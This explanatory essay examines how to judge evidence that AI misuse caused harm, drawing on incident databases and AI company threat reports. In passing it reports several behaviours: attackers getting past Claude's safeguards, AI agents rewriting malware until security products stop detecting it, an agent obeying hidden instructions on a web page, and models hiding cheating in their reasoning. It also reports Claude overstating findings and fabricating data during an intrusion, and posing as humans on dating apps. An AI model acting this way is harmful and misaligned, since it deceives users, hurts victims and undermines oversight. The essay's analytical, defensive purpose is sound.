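# Evidence that AI misuse causes real harm, and that defences against it work

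## What does it take to show that AI led to harm?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as defrauding people, breaking into computers, spreading covert propaganda, making sexual images of someone without consent, or working towards a weapon. The term excludes accidents and incompetent use. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) draws this boundary by requiring intent. Some researchers test what AI models could do for a criminal, a spy or a terrorist, and others collect cases in which such people used them. It is harder to establish whether anyone ended up worse off because of the AI. A company that blocks a request or bans an account faces the same difficulty in showing that harm fell as a result.

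A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 shows why it is difficult to establish that AI led to harm. A gunman killed two people and wounded six, and prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder and attempted murder. A year later, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, after prosecutors had reviewed chat logs between the chatbot and the accused (Schneider, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, 2026). State authorities say that ChatGPT gave the shooter information relevant to the time, place and weapon, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that the chatbot gave factual answers available from public sources on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal.

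Even if both sides agreed on every line of the logs, they would not know whether the accused could have found the same facts with a search engine in ten minutes, whether the model's answers changed his plan, or whether he would have hurt fewer people without them. OpenAI's reply that the information was public, if true, shows that he could have found it elsewhere, but not that he would have. The existence of the logs does not prove that the chatbot influenced him either. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day, according to OpenAI's spokeswoman (WYSU, 2026), so some violent offenders will have a chat history even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

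### From capability to harm

Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" in which a person acquires the necessary capabilities and misuses them, harm follows by some route, and others respond. Dividing the chain into smaller steps helps when assessing evidence, because different kinds of records bear on different steps.

| Link | What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
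| Capability | The model can do the task, or a useful part of it | Benchmarks, expert tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful output) |
| Access | The person can reach that model, and its safeguards let the request through | Account records, release terms, tests of safeguards |
| Attempt | The person sets out to do harm and uses the model for it | Chat logs, seized devices, companies' threat reports |
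| Uplift | The person does better than with the other tools to hand | Controlled studies with a comparison group |
| Completed act | The intrusion, fraud or attack takes place | Victims' reports, forensic traces, court findings |
| Harm | Someone is worse off | Deaths, injuries, money lost, data stolen |

Uplift is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened without AI, so even a complete chat log cannot contain it. The other links are conditions or events, which can leave traces.

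The chain can also break at any point. A model's ability to design toxic molecules matters little to someone who cannot obtain the ingredients and make them. Anderljung and Hazell use this example to show that AI usually has to be combined with other capabilities before it does damage. People may also lack access to the most capable models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a researcher who spent weeks using Claude to plan potentially dangerous work on bird flu. Filters on the company's stronger models confined the researcher to its weakest ones, so what the best model could have contributed was irrelevant in this case.

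Sometimes there is evidence of capability, access and an attempt, but little evidence of harm. The same report describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers.

People arguing about misuse often conflate four claims that each need their own evidence: that a model can do something dangerous, that somebody used it that way, that it helped them, and that harm followed which would not otherwise have happened. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. Anthropic writes that evaluations give evidence of capability but "cannot concretely demonstrate" that anyone would use that capability to develop biological weapons in the real world. The same reasoning applies to hacking and fraud, because a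 test records only what a model does when a tester asks.

The bird flu case shows how much the evidence for the remaining claims can differ. Use is well documented, with thousands of messages over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the help was modest, mainly clerical assistance with data analysis, study design and ideas. There is no harm to report. The company describes a research plan in its early phases and does not assert that the scientists in its biological cases meant to hurt anyone. A headline about a chatbot "used in" dangerous virus research would be accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for the strongest of the four claims.

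### Compared with what?

The fourth claim contains a counterfactual about what would have happened without the AI but with all other tools still available. The right comparison for a fraudster with a chatbot is therefore the same fraudster with a search engine, templates, translation software and criminal contacts.

Uplift is the gain in a person's ability to do a task with AI, compared with similar people using other available tools. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no gain. If people without AI cannot do the task, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made an incapable person capable. The ratio needs to be reported with its baseline, because a rise in success from 1% to 3% and a rise from 30% to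 90% both give a ratio of 3, even though the second adds thirty times as many successes for the same number of attempts.

Measuring uplift takes an experiment in which some participants can use the model and others cannot. Red-teaming does not measure uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these exercises typically end once harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search.

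The word "uplift" has no fixed meaning. In its hacking cases, Anthropic uses it for "the AI capability boost, or how much more harm was caused" with AI than without. Those are two different quantities. An intruder may work three times as fast with AI and steal nothing more, while a small gain in skill may be just enough to get past the only barrier protecting a hospital.

Marginal risk is the risk an AI model adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) popularised this framing for models whose weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, anyone can download. Members of the same group had recommended it in an earlier policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Marginal risk is broader than uplift, which concerns one person doing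 a task, because it concerns society and so also depends on how many people attempt the task and how well defences cope.

Kapoor and colleagues ask an analyst to go through six steps:

1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists already.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Give evidence of what the model adds.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
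6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They then checked seven published misuse analyses against the list and found six incomplete. They added that the six were not necessarily wrong, but that none of them alone showed an increase in risk from open models.

The framework gives different answers for different threats. The researchers found considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without consent. Older image editors could produce such pictures, but open models let non-experts make them of specific people, and real victims had already come forward. The researchers judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, partly because attackers and defenders had both long had automated tools. That judgment dates from February 2024. By 2026 Anthropic was describing a group that used Claude, a closed model, to search for flaws around the clock and found more than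 a dozen possible new ones in a month. Findings about marginal risk can become outdated because models improve, as do the tools they are compared with.

The choice of baseline can also determine the answer. A new model may add a lot compared with a world that has no generative AI, but almost nothing compared with five rival models of equal strength. By the same comparison, each of those five also adds almost nothing. Companies have not settled on one baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out the thresholds at which firms promise stronger protection against hacking. It reports that Google DeepMind specifies a counterfactual, "without generative AI", while OpenAI's two thresholds specify none.

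### Attempts, success and damage

A simple model shows where AI could make a difference. For a given type of attack over a year,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Anterola and colleagues use this formula for hacking and biological risks. For each type of attack, they calculate it with and without AI and take the difference, then add up the differences. AI can affect any of the three factors. It may bring in more attackers or let each one try more often, make an attempt more likely to succeed, or make a successful attack worse.

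In an invented example, criminals without AI attempt 1,000 frauds a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. That gives 100 successes and $1 million in losses. With AI, attempts rise to 1,500 and the success rate rises to 12%, while the loss per victim stays the same, giving 180 successes and $1.8 million in losses. Expected harm is 1.8 times as high because there are 1.5 times as many attempts and each is 1.2 times as likely to succeed.

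Suppose AI raises fraudsters' success rate from 10% to 12% and lets them make 1,500 attempts instead of 1,000, so that successes rise from 100 to 180. A study that gave fraudsters, or volunteers standing in for them, a fixed task and compared success rates would find only the 1.2-fold increase in the success rate. The study would be sound, but it would miss most of the damage. Of the 80 extra successes, the higher success rate alone accounts for 20 and the extra attempts alone account for 50. The remaining 10 arise because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

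In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) call the ratio of success probabilities "efficacy uplift" (1.2 in the invented case) and the ratio of attack numbers "volume uplift" (1.5). They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, splitting volume into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and found that no single factor drove the added risk across all nine. They call their estimates illustrative. Nine human experts supplied figures for one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. For the scenario that both groups assessed, the humans expected far larger increases in total harm than the language models did, in places by more than a factor of ten.

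Their human experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a count has no upper limit. The disagreement is still a problem, because it is widest on the factors that a laboratory study cannot observe.

Total crime figures can't easily show that AI led to harm either. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An 80% rise from the central figure would bring it to $900 billion, which is still inside the interval. A consistent yearly series might reveal a rise even if nobody knew the true level, but it wouldn't show that AI caused it.

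### How many of the successes belong to AI?

Suppose investigators have a pile of successful frauds, all committed with AI. How many would have failed without it? Let RR, the risk ratio, be the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without. The attributable share is then

(RR − 1) / RR.

With a relative risk (RR) of 1.2, AI assistance accounts for 0.2 / 1.2, or one sixth, of the successful assisted frauds. In the invented example, 1,500 assisted attempts produced 180 successes. At the old 10% success rate, they would have produced 150, so AI accounts for 30 of the 180. The other five sixths would have succeeded anyway, even though their case files also record chatbot use.

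The result depends on several assumptions. The ratio must reflect only the AI's effect. If more skilled criminals adopt chatbots sooner, comparing users with non-users will overstate that effect. A ratio from a study must also hold for real offenders and real targets. The AI must never have caused an attempt to fail that would otherwise have worked. If it sometimes did, more than one sixth of the successes depended on it, because the ratio reflects the successes it added minus those it prevented. Finally, the result assumes that attempts that would have failed without the AI would not have succeeded on a later try.

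The weakest assumption behind the one-sixth estimate is that all 1,500 attempts would have taken place without AI. If the additional 500 happened only because a chatbot made fraud cheap or easy enough to try, then AI caused all 60 of their successes, as well as 20 of the 120 successes among the original 1,000 attempts. That makes 80 out of 180, or four ninths. The same case files are consistent with either figure, because the answer depends on why people made the attempts, which a study of success rates can't show.

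Both shares are averages over a group, so they do not show which victims would have escaped and cannot be applied to a single defendant. The Florida case does not even have a ratio to apply. The evidence that could help there is about one man: what he had decided before he opened the app, what else he had searched for, and whether his plan changed after the chatbot answered.

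## What must an incident record contain to count as evidence?

People who want to know how often cases like the Florida shooting happen can consult public collections of incident records, which are written accounts of events in which AI use reportedly caused harm or nearly did. These collections differ in what they count. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025, and their working definition includes near misses as well as actual harm.

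Four of the main collections differ in how they find cases. Contributors send articles to the AI Incident Database, where human editors apply the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort world news (*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). People curate AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) by hand, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label each one with the type of harm, its severity and possible causes.

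| Collection | What gets in | Sources | What one entry stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system played an important part | Mostly news articles; also court filings, academic papers and social media posts | A specific event or traceable episode, however many articles cover it |
| OECD monitor | Events in which AI led to harm ("incidents") or plausibly could ("hazards") | News articles from a monitoring service | A cluster of articles that software takes to be about one event |
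| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Public sources | An incident or a controversy |
| MIT tracker | Whatever the AI Incident Database has admitted | The AI Incident Database's reports | An AI Incident Database entry with new labels |

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that by mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's total is larger partly because its method lets in many more duplicates and general trend stories.

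### Alleged harm and actual cause

The AI Incident Database archives public allegations without ruling on whether its sources are right, and its editors mark the allegations with words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly". They admit a case only if the harm would probably not have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI system. This test is too weak to show that AI made a difference. Editors apply it using published reports, as part of a "60-Second Check" in their guide, and it admits harm that would have happened by another route. For example, a theft using a cloned voice would pass even if the fraudster would otherwise have stolen the same money with a forged email, because the method would have been different.

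A fairly good entry in the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* covers a knife attack in Zürich in October 2024 that seriously injured three five-year-old boys. Its title states that ChatGPT "was reportedly used" to plan the attack. The attached news report draws on the indictment, which describes both the use of ChatGPT and preparations that involved no AI. An indictment is still an allegation, but prosecutors draw it up after an investigation, so it is decent evidence that the attacker used the chatbot. It doesn't show whether he would have attacked without ChatGPT.

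The OECD's labels need more caution, because the organisation does not independently verify the articles it collects. Language models classify each article, and each event gets the label that most of its articles received. Some labels do not fit the OECD's own definitions. The OECD entry *AI-Generated In-Browser Ransomware Technique Emerges via DeepSeek* (2026) describes malicious code that researchers say an AI model generated. The monitor labels it an incident because the code "can cause harm", but that is the OECD's definition of a hazard.

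Human coders have trouble too, especially with intent, which separates misuse from accident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two team members coded the incidents independently. Their agreement on what had gone wrong, measured on a sample of 150, was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.80 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions. Whether a use was malicious or merely improper was among the distinctions they agreed on least, so a count of "misuse incidents" depends partly on who does the coding.

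### Why counts do not give rates

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people report them, how much AI is in use, and how often each use does harm. In their example, reported driverless car crashes in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove more than three times as far in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

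Calculating the rate of harm from misuse requires the total number of attempts, including those that failed or that nobody noticed. Criminals do not report their attempts, so misuse has no equivalent of the miles driven used to calculate crash rates. Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and to deepfake investment scams. They classified both as "unclassifiable" because they could not tell whether harm per attempt was rising or falling.

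The numerator, the number of recorded cases, is also unreliable. Before a case enters a database, someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to someone who will report it. The database's editors then have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. If half the remaining cases were lost at each of these six stages, fewer than 2% would reach the database. If journalists then reported twice as many cases, the count would double with no change in harm.

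These losses are uneven. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database probably over-represents cases that happened in rich countries, involved well-known firms, made dramatic news or appeared in the English-language press. Successful misuse can also hide the AI's role. For example, someone who falls for a convincing cloned voice may never learn that it was a clone.

Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage, such as reports of a trial years afterwards, is likely to become a separate entry. In July 2026 the monitor gained two entries about an attacker called JADEPUFFER. The OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) describes an AI agent that encrypted or deleted a company's database records, and *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026) describes attacks on AI model files. These may be separate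 attacks, but anyone who treated each entry as a different attacker would count JADEPUFFER twice.

Other entries do not describe a single event. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026) reports a 70% rise in weekly cyberattacks since 2023, and *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers more than 300 other incidents. Each adds one to the total. The AI Incident Database normally excludes aggregate claims like these.

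Removing duplicates and trend stories can greatly reduce an incident count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. These cases are mostly not misuse, but counting them raises the same problem. The search found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and trend stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

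Even a catalogue without duplicates may consist mostly of events that hurt nobody. Kumar and colleagues built a registry of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. After they merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates, 487 records remained, of which only 184 involved actual harm. Of the 285 records that came from researchers' demonstrations or from responsible disclosure of security flaws, 5 involved actual harm.

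### Are the totals at least a lower bound?

Mengesha and colleagues, who include McGregor, a co-author of the AI Incident Database's guide, accept most of these objections but defend a limited use of the totals. They argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This is plausible for harm that AI was involved in, but the argument is weaker for harm that would not have happened without AI.

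Suppose there are N harmful events in which someone misused AI. A database captures a share r of them, and only a share v of its entries are real, distinct events of this kind. The database then has rN / v entries. If a share a of the events would not have happened without AI, the number due to AI is aN. The count of entries is a lower bound on that number only if

r ≤ a × v.

In the invented fraud example, where every attempt would have happened anyway, AI accounted for one sixth of the successful assisted frauds. If half the entries in a database are valid, the number of entries is a lower bound on the frauds AI accounted for as long as the database captures no more than one twelfth (about 8%) of all successful assisted frauds. That is easy to believe, because most fraud never makes the news.

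The claim that an incident count is a lower bound is much harder to believe for mass shootings and terrorist attacks, the gravest kinds of misuse, because the press covers most of them. Mengesha and colleagues note, however, that national security can keep some terrorism cases out of view. Suppose a database captured 80% of attacks in which the attacker had used a chatbot. Even if every entry were valid, its count would be a lower bound on the attacks that depended on the chatbot only if at least 80% of all attacks involving chatbot use did.

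Even when the bound holds, it may provide very little information. For deepfake investment scams in 2025, the researchers' software found 21 matching entries in the AI Incident Database and estimated the number of victims at between 23 and 970,166.

A rising lower bound on harm does not prove that harm is rising. Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons over time are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel out, but this requires a stable method. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and then began relabelling its older entries, so comparisons across that date are reliable only for relabelled entries.

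### A checklist for a causal claim

A single well-documented case can be better evidence of cause than a thousand thin ones. To support the claim that AI led to harm that would not otherwise have happened, a record should contain the following:

1. Confirmation of the harm by the victim or an official body, such as a court or regulator.
2. Logs or seized devices that show the person using AI.
3. The model and version, and the safeguards in force at the time.
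4. The particular step that the AI helped with.
5. The person's skill, and the other tools they had.
6. An argued counterfactual.
7. Review by someone with separate evidence.

Items 1 and 2 establish that harm occurred and that the person used AI. The model's version matters because a product can change a great deal while keeping its name, so testing today's ChatGPT may reveal little about how it would have answered two years ago. The step the AI helped with matters because a chatbot that polished a ransom note contributed less than one that found the way into the network.

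News reports are least likely to cover the fifth and sixth items, and without them a record shows only that AI was present. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI, but investigators can argue from evidence about it. The case that the AI made much difference would be stronger if the person had failed repeatedly at a step, got past it soon after consulting the model, and had no accomplice who could have done it. Similar attacks by the same person before chatbots existed would count against it.

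Articles count as separate evidence only if they draw on different sources, so ten outlets that repeat one press release count as one source. AI companies' own threat reports can supply logs that nobody else has, but for that reason outsiders often cannot check the logs without evidence from the victim or the police.

A record that lacks some of these items may still be true. It just cannot carry a causal claim on its own.

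### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files and demands payment. PromptLock used a language model to write parts of its own code as it ran. The announcement described it as a proof of concept and reported no attacks that used it.

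ESET had found the PromptLock samples on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for analysis. On 3 September it added a note to its research post saying that academics had contacted it about a prototype that "closely resembles" the samples. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, published by New York University's engineering school, NYU Tandon, describes PromptLock as "not actual malware but a research prototype", built by the doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues to show that language models could carry out a complete attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NYU team had itself uploaded the prototype.

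| Checklist item | What the PromptLock record contains |
|---|---|
| Confirmed harm | None. ESET had not seen it in an attack, and NYU built it as a demonstration. |
| Evidence of AI use | Strong. The samples contain the prompts for the model. There are no logs from an attacker because there was no attacker. |
| Model and safeguards | ESET identified the model as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, running locally, but did not describe how its safeguards responded. |
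| Step the AI helped with | Clear. The model wrote scripts that the program then ran. |
| Skill and other tools | The builders were university researchers, so the record gives no information about what a criminal could do. |
| Argued counterfactual | None. There was no harm to compare with anything. |
| Separate evidence | Yes. NYU knew what it had built without relying on ESET's analysis. |

The technical evidence was good. ESET published seven file fingerprints, which other companies could use to recognise the same files. Such fingerprints are a kind of indicator of compromise, a trace that lets others check whether an intrusion took place. But ESET could not tell from the files alone who had made them or why, and learned this only when the researchers got in touch.

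After the correction, ESET still called the samples "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". That is defensible as a claim about capability, since the program did use a model as ESET described, but it is not evidence that ransomware victims are worse off because of AI. The case is also not a test of NYU's statement that the system required no coding knowledge, because experts built it. Testing that statement would require novices, a comparison group and a safe task.

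The AI Incident Database's rules normally exclude proofs of concept that have harmed nobody, such as the ransomware prototype that NYU researchers built. The OECD monitor correctly included the prototype as a hazard, but only by a narrow margin. Its entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), lists five articles, and the language model labelled two of them as incidents with harm that had already happened. If the model had labelled one more article that way, the majority rule would have recorded a university experiment as a case of AI causing harm.

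### Incident analysis for AI agents

When an AI agent can take many actions on its own, investigators also need to work out which actions were the agent's and which were the person's. Public databases rarely contain enough information for this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a method adapted from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. Investigators list possible causes and then look for information that would test each one.

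Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as the task the agent received and the tools it could use. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent took in information, reasoned or acted. If an agent reads a web page containing hidden malicious instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger, poor input filtering would be a system factor, the malicious page would be a contextual factor, and treating text on the page as an order from the user would be a cognitive error.

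To test such explanations, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about its tools. The logs should cover the user's prompts, the agent's actions and, where possible, its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes as it works. Some of this is too sensitive to publish, so Ezell and colleagues separate what an incident report should include from what companies should keep and show to investigators on request.

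The OECD's summary of JADEPUFFER states that the agent ran its extortion campaign "without human intervention". A more detailed record could let readers check this claim. Logs could show who chose the target and whether anyone corrected the agent during the attack. Details of the system could show how much of the attack a person had scripted in advance, and details of the tools could show how much ordinary hacking software did. Such uncertainty is common. Kumar and colleagues marked the agent's causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records.

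The method has limits when applied to misuse. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may leave no logs with any company, so investigators would have to seize the machine. A chain of thought can also be misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour. An account of why an agent acted also doesn't show what the user would have done without the agent.

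Logs and system access can still help investigators estimate what would have happened without the agent. A log may show where someone was stuck before the agent took over. With access to the same system, investigators could repeat that step in a safe test environment, using an older model or only conventional tools, and see whether it still succeeds.

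## What do AI companies' own reports of misuse establish?

Some AI companies publish threat reports describing the misuse their investigators found and what they did about it. These reports are good evidence that people try to misuse AI, but weaker evidence of harm, because most of the harm happens where the company can't observe it.

### What a provider can see

A provider can usually read a user's prompts and the model's replies. If the model works as an agent, the provider may also see the commands it runs and their results. Account records show login addresses and links to other accounts. Together, these can reveal things that an outside investigator would struggle to find. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. A test firing apparently failed, and the company could tell because the users came back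 within hours to work out why.

A provider can directly observe only what happens on its own service. Anthropic writes that it can no longer see an influence operation once the operation is live, and then depends on open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting. It also cannot see what users do with other models. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it.

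Accounts also don't reliably show how many people are involved or who they are. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a single account relayed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. A politically motivated hacker used stolen access keys for a month, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

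### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by GTG-1002, its label for a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

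The logs support the claim of heavy automation, since they show several operations per second for sustained periods, faster than any person could type. The percentage is harder to interpret, because it depends on what counts as work. In one of Anthropic's two example sequences, Claude worked for one to four hours and people for two to ten minutes; in the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and people for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did about 3–5% of the work in these examples, whereas Anthropic puts their share of the whole campaign's effort at 10–20%. Some of Claude's work was also wasted, because it often overstated its findings and occasionally made data up, and some of the login details it claimed to have obtained did not work.

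None of these percentages measures uplift. The attackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which already automate parts of an intrusion. Anthropic gives no figures for what the attackers could have done with those tools alone.

A more basic objection is that the report contains no indicators of compromise and names no victims. ESET published seven file fingerprints for PromptLock, which was never used in an attack, while Anthropic published none for a campaign that it believes broke into government agencies. Security teams therefore could not use the report to search their own networks for the group, and sceptics could not confirm that the intrusions had taken place. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the report, which partly advertises how much its model can do and ends by urging security teams to try AI for defence. But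 Anthropic admits that the attackers got round Claude's safeguards for long enough to launch the campaign, and a company has little reason to invent that.

Anthropic argues that publishing helps other defenders prepare for a method of attack it expects to spread. They can do that without server addresses, and the company also shared information privately with authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations. File fingerprints might have helped little, because legitimate security testers use the same public tools. The attackers' server addresses would have been more useful, but even a full list of indicators could not have confirmed the 80–90% figure. A server address can show that an intruder entered a network, but outsiders would need access to the logs to check whether a person or a model chose the commands.

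### Speed, scale and depth

The September 2026 report improves on this by including indicators for many of its cases and an attempt to judge uplift by how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Speed and scale affect expected harm mainly through the number of attempts, while depth affects it through the chance of success and the damage done.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, reportedly went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The hacker who used stolen access keys reportedly worked alone, tracked 42 target organisations and broke into at least 14.

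But these numbers cover only attackers who used AI. Three hours is evidence that AI made them faster only if they, or people like them, took longer without it. Anthropic asserts that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an informed judgement from professional investigators, but they don't support it with timings from comparable groups. They also chose the cases for being notable and new, and say the cases are not typical, so three hours may be unusually fast even among attackers who use AI.

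### GTG-20006 and the hotel networks

Outsiders can check more about GTG-20006 than about GTG-1002. Anthropic's evidence about this group is consistent with public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then used that access to send malware to guests. Anthropic's most important claim about AI is that when security products detected the malware, AI agents noticed and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it.

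Microsoft (2026) had already described the hotel intrusions on 31 July, under the name CaptiveCrunch. It found widespread compromise of Wi-Fi networks in several countries and published four web domains, six network addresses and two file fingerprints, with the date it first saw each one. According to SecurityWeek, the security company ReliaQuest had reported part of the campaign eight days before Microsoft, though without a clear attribution. Microsoft's account also matches Anthropic's in detail. Anthropic lists Windows malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft describes malware that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service".

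Microsoft also states that the group used AI to support "a significant portion" of its operations. This may not be independent confirmation of Anthropic's account, because Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation and does not explain how far the statement rests on their data. Microsoft describes only one clue of its own, and it is weak. Its analysts thought an AI assistant might have helped write one malicious program because the code was consistent and heavily commented.

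| Claim about GTG-20006 | Who has evidence | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The group took over hotel guest Wi-Fi | Microsoft, ReliaQuest and Anthropic | Yes, with Microsoft's indicators |
| It is part of Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft, from technical overlaps and similar victims; Anthropic finds its own evidence consistent | Partly |
| AI supported much of the campaign | Anthropic, from its logs; Microsoft, on a basis that it does not spell out | Barely |
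| AI agents rewrote malware after detection | Anthropic only; Microsoft saw rapid revisions but does not attribute them to AI | No |
| The group stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government body | Anthropic only | Not without the victim, which Anthropic does not name |
| The group did more damage than it would have without AI | Nobody has measured this | No |

Russian spies would probably have gone after many of the same targets without AI. Midnight Blizzard has a long record of spying on governments. Microsoft links the sign-in phishing in the hotel campaign to operations the group has run since August 2024, and does not consider the technique fundamentally new.

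The group's long history also provides a way to measure uplift. Microsoft may have records of how long the group took to replace a detected piece of malware before and after it adopted AI. A drop from weeks to hours would be real evidence that AI had made the group faster, unless it had also hired more programmers. So far, Anthropic writes only that attackers can outpace detection in this way "at least in theory".

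### Exposure without measured loss

In fraud cases, a provider may know exactly what its model told the victims but not what they lost. A China-based app studio, which Anthropic labels GTG-15001, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Users got a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more with coins bought in the app.

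AI's role is unusually clear here, because Claude itself kept up the pretence. But Anthropic did not report how many people bought coins or how much they spent. As an invented example, if 2% of the 25,000 spent $20 each, they lost $10,000 in total. If 20% spent $200 each, they lost $1 million. Both totals are consistent with Anthropic's report. Payment companies would know the actual total. Apple and Google might know only part of it, because the apps could send payments through outside processors.

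Some users told a persona about serious illness or acute distress and got a reply in character, so the harm may not have been only financial. It is also unclear what the studio would have done without Claude. It already paid real people to appear in the apps, roughly one for every three AI personas, and could have hired more of them or run a smaller service. The figure of 25,000 is a reasonable minimum for the number of people exposed to the deception in those two weeks, but it does not show how many of them lost money or how many would not have been exposed if the studio had no AI.

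Reports on propaganda have the same limitation. Anthropic rates each influence operation on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories, from content confined to one community on one platform to very wide public exposure. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic reached category four because a radio station broadcast its material every day. The scale does not measure whether listeners changed their minds. AI also did not create the station's audience, since the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had set the station up in 2017.

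### The 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show whether misuse is getting worse. To look for trends, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Their paper, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of intruders' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations. The most common use, in 69% of accounts, was developing tools such as malware. Only 6.5% used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network.

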